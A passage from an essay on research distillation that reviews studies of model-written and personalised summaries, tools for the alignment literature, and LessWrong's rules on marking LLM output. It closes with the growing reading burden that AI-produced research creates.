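The differences in structure matter more for distillation. Liu and colleagues found that human writers reorganised the material and compressed it more, while models kept closer to the order of the source. Olah and Carter thought that a good explanation usually transforms an idea, and a text that follows the original paragraph by paragraph does little of this.

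Liu and colleagues also found a flaw in the usual way of checking facts, which counts anything absent from the source as an error. On science news, human writers scored below the models' average under this rule because they had added background. Their scores recovered once the checkers could consult outside knowledge. The same rule would count Wache's coloured squares and circles as errors, since Garrabrant's theory doesn't need them. Studies of summaries therefore provide little evidence about whether a model can invent the right example.

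### Fitting the explanation to the reader

A chatbot's clearest advantage over an article is that it can respond to the reader. *ReLay* (Chan, Han et al., 2026) tested this with 50 people who had no medical training. Each read three expert-written summaries of medical reviews and answered questions on them. For three other reviews, they asked a GPT-5.2 chatbot at least three questions, and it then wrote a summary based on those questions. The average comprehension score was 9.83 with the chatbot and 9.03 with the experts' summaries. Twenty-seven participants did better with the chatbot and 13 did worse.

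The experiment can't show that fitting the text to the reader caused the gain, because the two conditions also differed in length, style and time spent on the topic. Everyone did the expert-written half first, so practice may also have helped. The results cover only the 50 people who finished, out of 128 who could have taken part.

Personalising also had a drawback. In a separate test, Chan and colleagues had GPT-5.2 write summaries with and without a profile of the reader, and checked the explanations the model added against medical literature. The literature supported 64% of them without the profile and 51% with it. Some of the unsupported statements may be true, because the check used only five short extracts for each claim. But confused readers ask for explanations that go beyond the paper, and they are badly placed to check them.

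People's opinions of the summaries had almost no relation to how much they understood. In an earlier study with 150 participants, *Are LLM-generated plain language summaries truly understandable?* (2025), readers rated model-written and human-written summaries about equally but understood more from the human ones. These results suggest that non-experts can't recognise a good explanation unless somebody tests them. Wentworth had expected that they could, but the results support his advice to have readers use what they learned.

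Simpler wording isn't always an improvement. In *A Human-in-the-Loop Corpus for LLM-Based Simplification of Scientific Summaries* (2026), readers with scientific training preferred a model's simplified version for understanding in 73 of 92 judgements, but replacing a term such as "NP-hard" (roughly, at least as hard as a large family of difficult computing problems) with a loose paraphrase made the text less precise. Shorter text isn't always easier to read either, and newcomers often need a longer explanation. *Not too long do read* (2025) found that very short model-written summaries could be harder to read than the abstracts they came from.

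### Tools for the alignment literature

None of these studies tested alignment research, where arguments are spread over forum threads and authors change their minds. Some people in the field have tried to build tools for it. Jacques, an independent alignment researcher, helped create the Alignment Research Dataset, which later became the backend of Stampy.ai, the chatbot of AISafety.info. He then started an Alignment Research Assistant, a set of language models that would help with each part of a project. It would pick out the parts of new papers that a particular researcher would find valuable, because reading papers is slow and often not worthwhile. He also wanted to link the field's open questions to the criticisms people had made of them.

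This is meant to reduce noise, the form of research debt that Olah and Carter thought experts feel most. Jacques hoped to make alignment research 10 to 100 times more productive in the last year before AI becomes an existential danger, and gave himself two or three months to find out whether other researchers found the tool useful. The result does not seem to be public. The report-writing systems did badly at connecting claims with their criticisms, so such a tool would need testing on that in particular.

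Topos Institute's 2025 proposal for reusable diagrams and widgets calls for "cognitive compilers", tools that would translate technical research for readers as a compiler translates a program for a machine. It doesn't mention language models. According to the proposal, every Distill article needed a visualisation expert, a web developer and a subject specialist. Language models can now do some of the web developer's work. LessWrong's editor lets authors put interactive widgets in their posts, and Claude wrote the one in the announcement.

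Cheaper tools may not attract contributors. Topos Institute points to alphaXiv, where anyone can comment on research papers but most papers have no comments. Topos wants institutions to give credit for explanations, for instance by assigning them permanent identifiers like those papers have and counting how often others reuse them.

### LessWrong's rules on model-written text

LessWrong, where much alignment research first appears, has become stricter about AI-written text. In 2025 it told authors who used AI to spend at least a minute on every 50 words, include nothing they hadn't verified, and avoid the typical style of an AI assistant. The last rule was effectively a ban, which moderators enforced mostly on new users.

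Under the 2026 rules, LessWrong requires authors to put "LLM output" in a marked block that names the model. This includes text that a model wrote and a person edited, or that a person wrote and a model substantially revised. Authors don't have to mark light edits, code (including widgets), or facts, arguments and examples that a model helped them find, provided they write the sentences themselves. An LLM detector automatically rejects posts that score too high, even from established users. An AI agent can post only with a person who puts real work into the text and vouches for it, unless the agent has little-known information that it believes would greatly improve humanity's chances of a good future.

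The moderators' main reason is that readers treat a post as testimony. If someone asks an author why they are confident in a claim, "I didn't write that sentence" is a bad answer. This matters for distillation because some of the most useful sentences in an explanation are about the explainer. When Alexander wrote that the neutron analogy confused him, readers learned where a careful person gets stuck, which they could not learn from the same sentence written by a model imitating him.

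Neel Nanda, who works on interpretability, objected that the rules seemed to cover several of his own widely read posts. He dictates a draft, has Gemini turn it into prose in his style, and edits the result. He proposed that authors simply declare that they stand behind the text as if they had written it. A moderator replied that people, including many well-regarded users, are surprisingly bad at judging whether this is true, but the team cleared Nanda's posts. Another moderator was more worried than his colleagues that model-written text would harm the site's culture, and would have made the blocks look like quotations.

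The rules allow a distiller to use a model as a critic. One commenter asked a model what a researcher who works on making current AI methods safe might think of a draft. The commenter reported that the post became much better but was still unpublished. SERI MATS trainees had needed a partner to tell them where a draft was confusing. A model is always available to do this, though nobody seems to have checked whether it identifies the same passages that confuse human readers.

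### More explanations and more to explain

Language models could help most with texts that nobody has distilled. Instead of taking up a theorist's time, a reader stuck on the definition of an inframeasure can now ask a model to explain it in words, give an example, and describe what would go wrong without it. Even an answer that is wrong in places may help the reader return to the original posts, where they can check it.

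These conversations are private, however, so if a chatbot makes the same mistake with a hundred people, each has to notice it alone. When Wache's readers found a mistake in her argument about hidden causes, she corrected the post for everyone who read it later. Public explanations also give a field shared examples and vocabulary, which a hundred separate answers may not. A reader could publish a good explanation from a model, but would first have to check it and either rewrite it or put it in a marked block.

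Models also add to what people have to read. The earlier cost formula assumed that each researcher writes one piece. If each now produces *k* pieces with a model's help, the bill becomes

*ka* + *kb*(N − 1)

A model can make *a*, the effort of writing, very small, but the total reading effort grows in proportion to *k* unless *b*, the effort of reading each piece, falls just as fast. LessWrong's moderators already report a daily flood of posts from new users who wrongly claim to stand behind text that a model mostly wrote.

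Research by AI systems could increase the load much further. If a model wrote 700 mathematics papers in a year (an invented figure), reading them all would take one person 2,100 hours, more than a working year, at the three hours per paper that the earlier example assumed for careful write-ups. Three hours is surely too low an estimate for a research mathematics paper.

Some of those papers might come with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. A Lean proof can show that a theorem is true without anyone understanding why, so readers would still need the motivation, examples and intuitive story that Wentworth wanted from distillers. A model could write those too, and a mathematician could at least check its explanation against the proof. An argument about takeoff speed has no such proof, so someone checking a model's explanation of it has to go back to what the debaters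 wrote.
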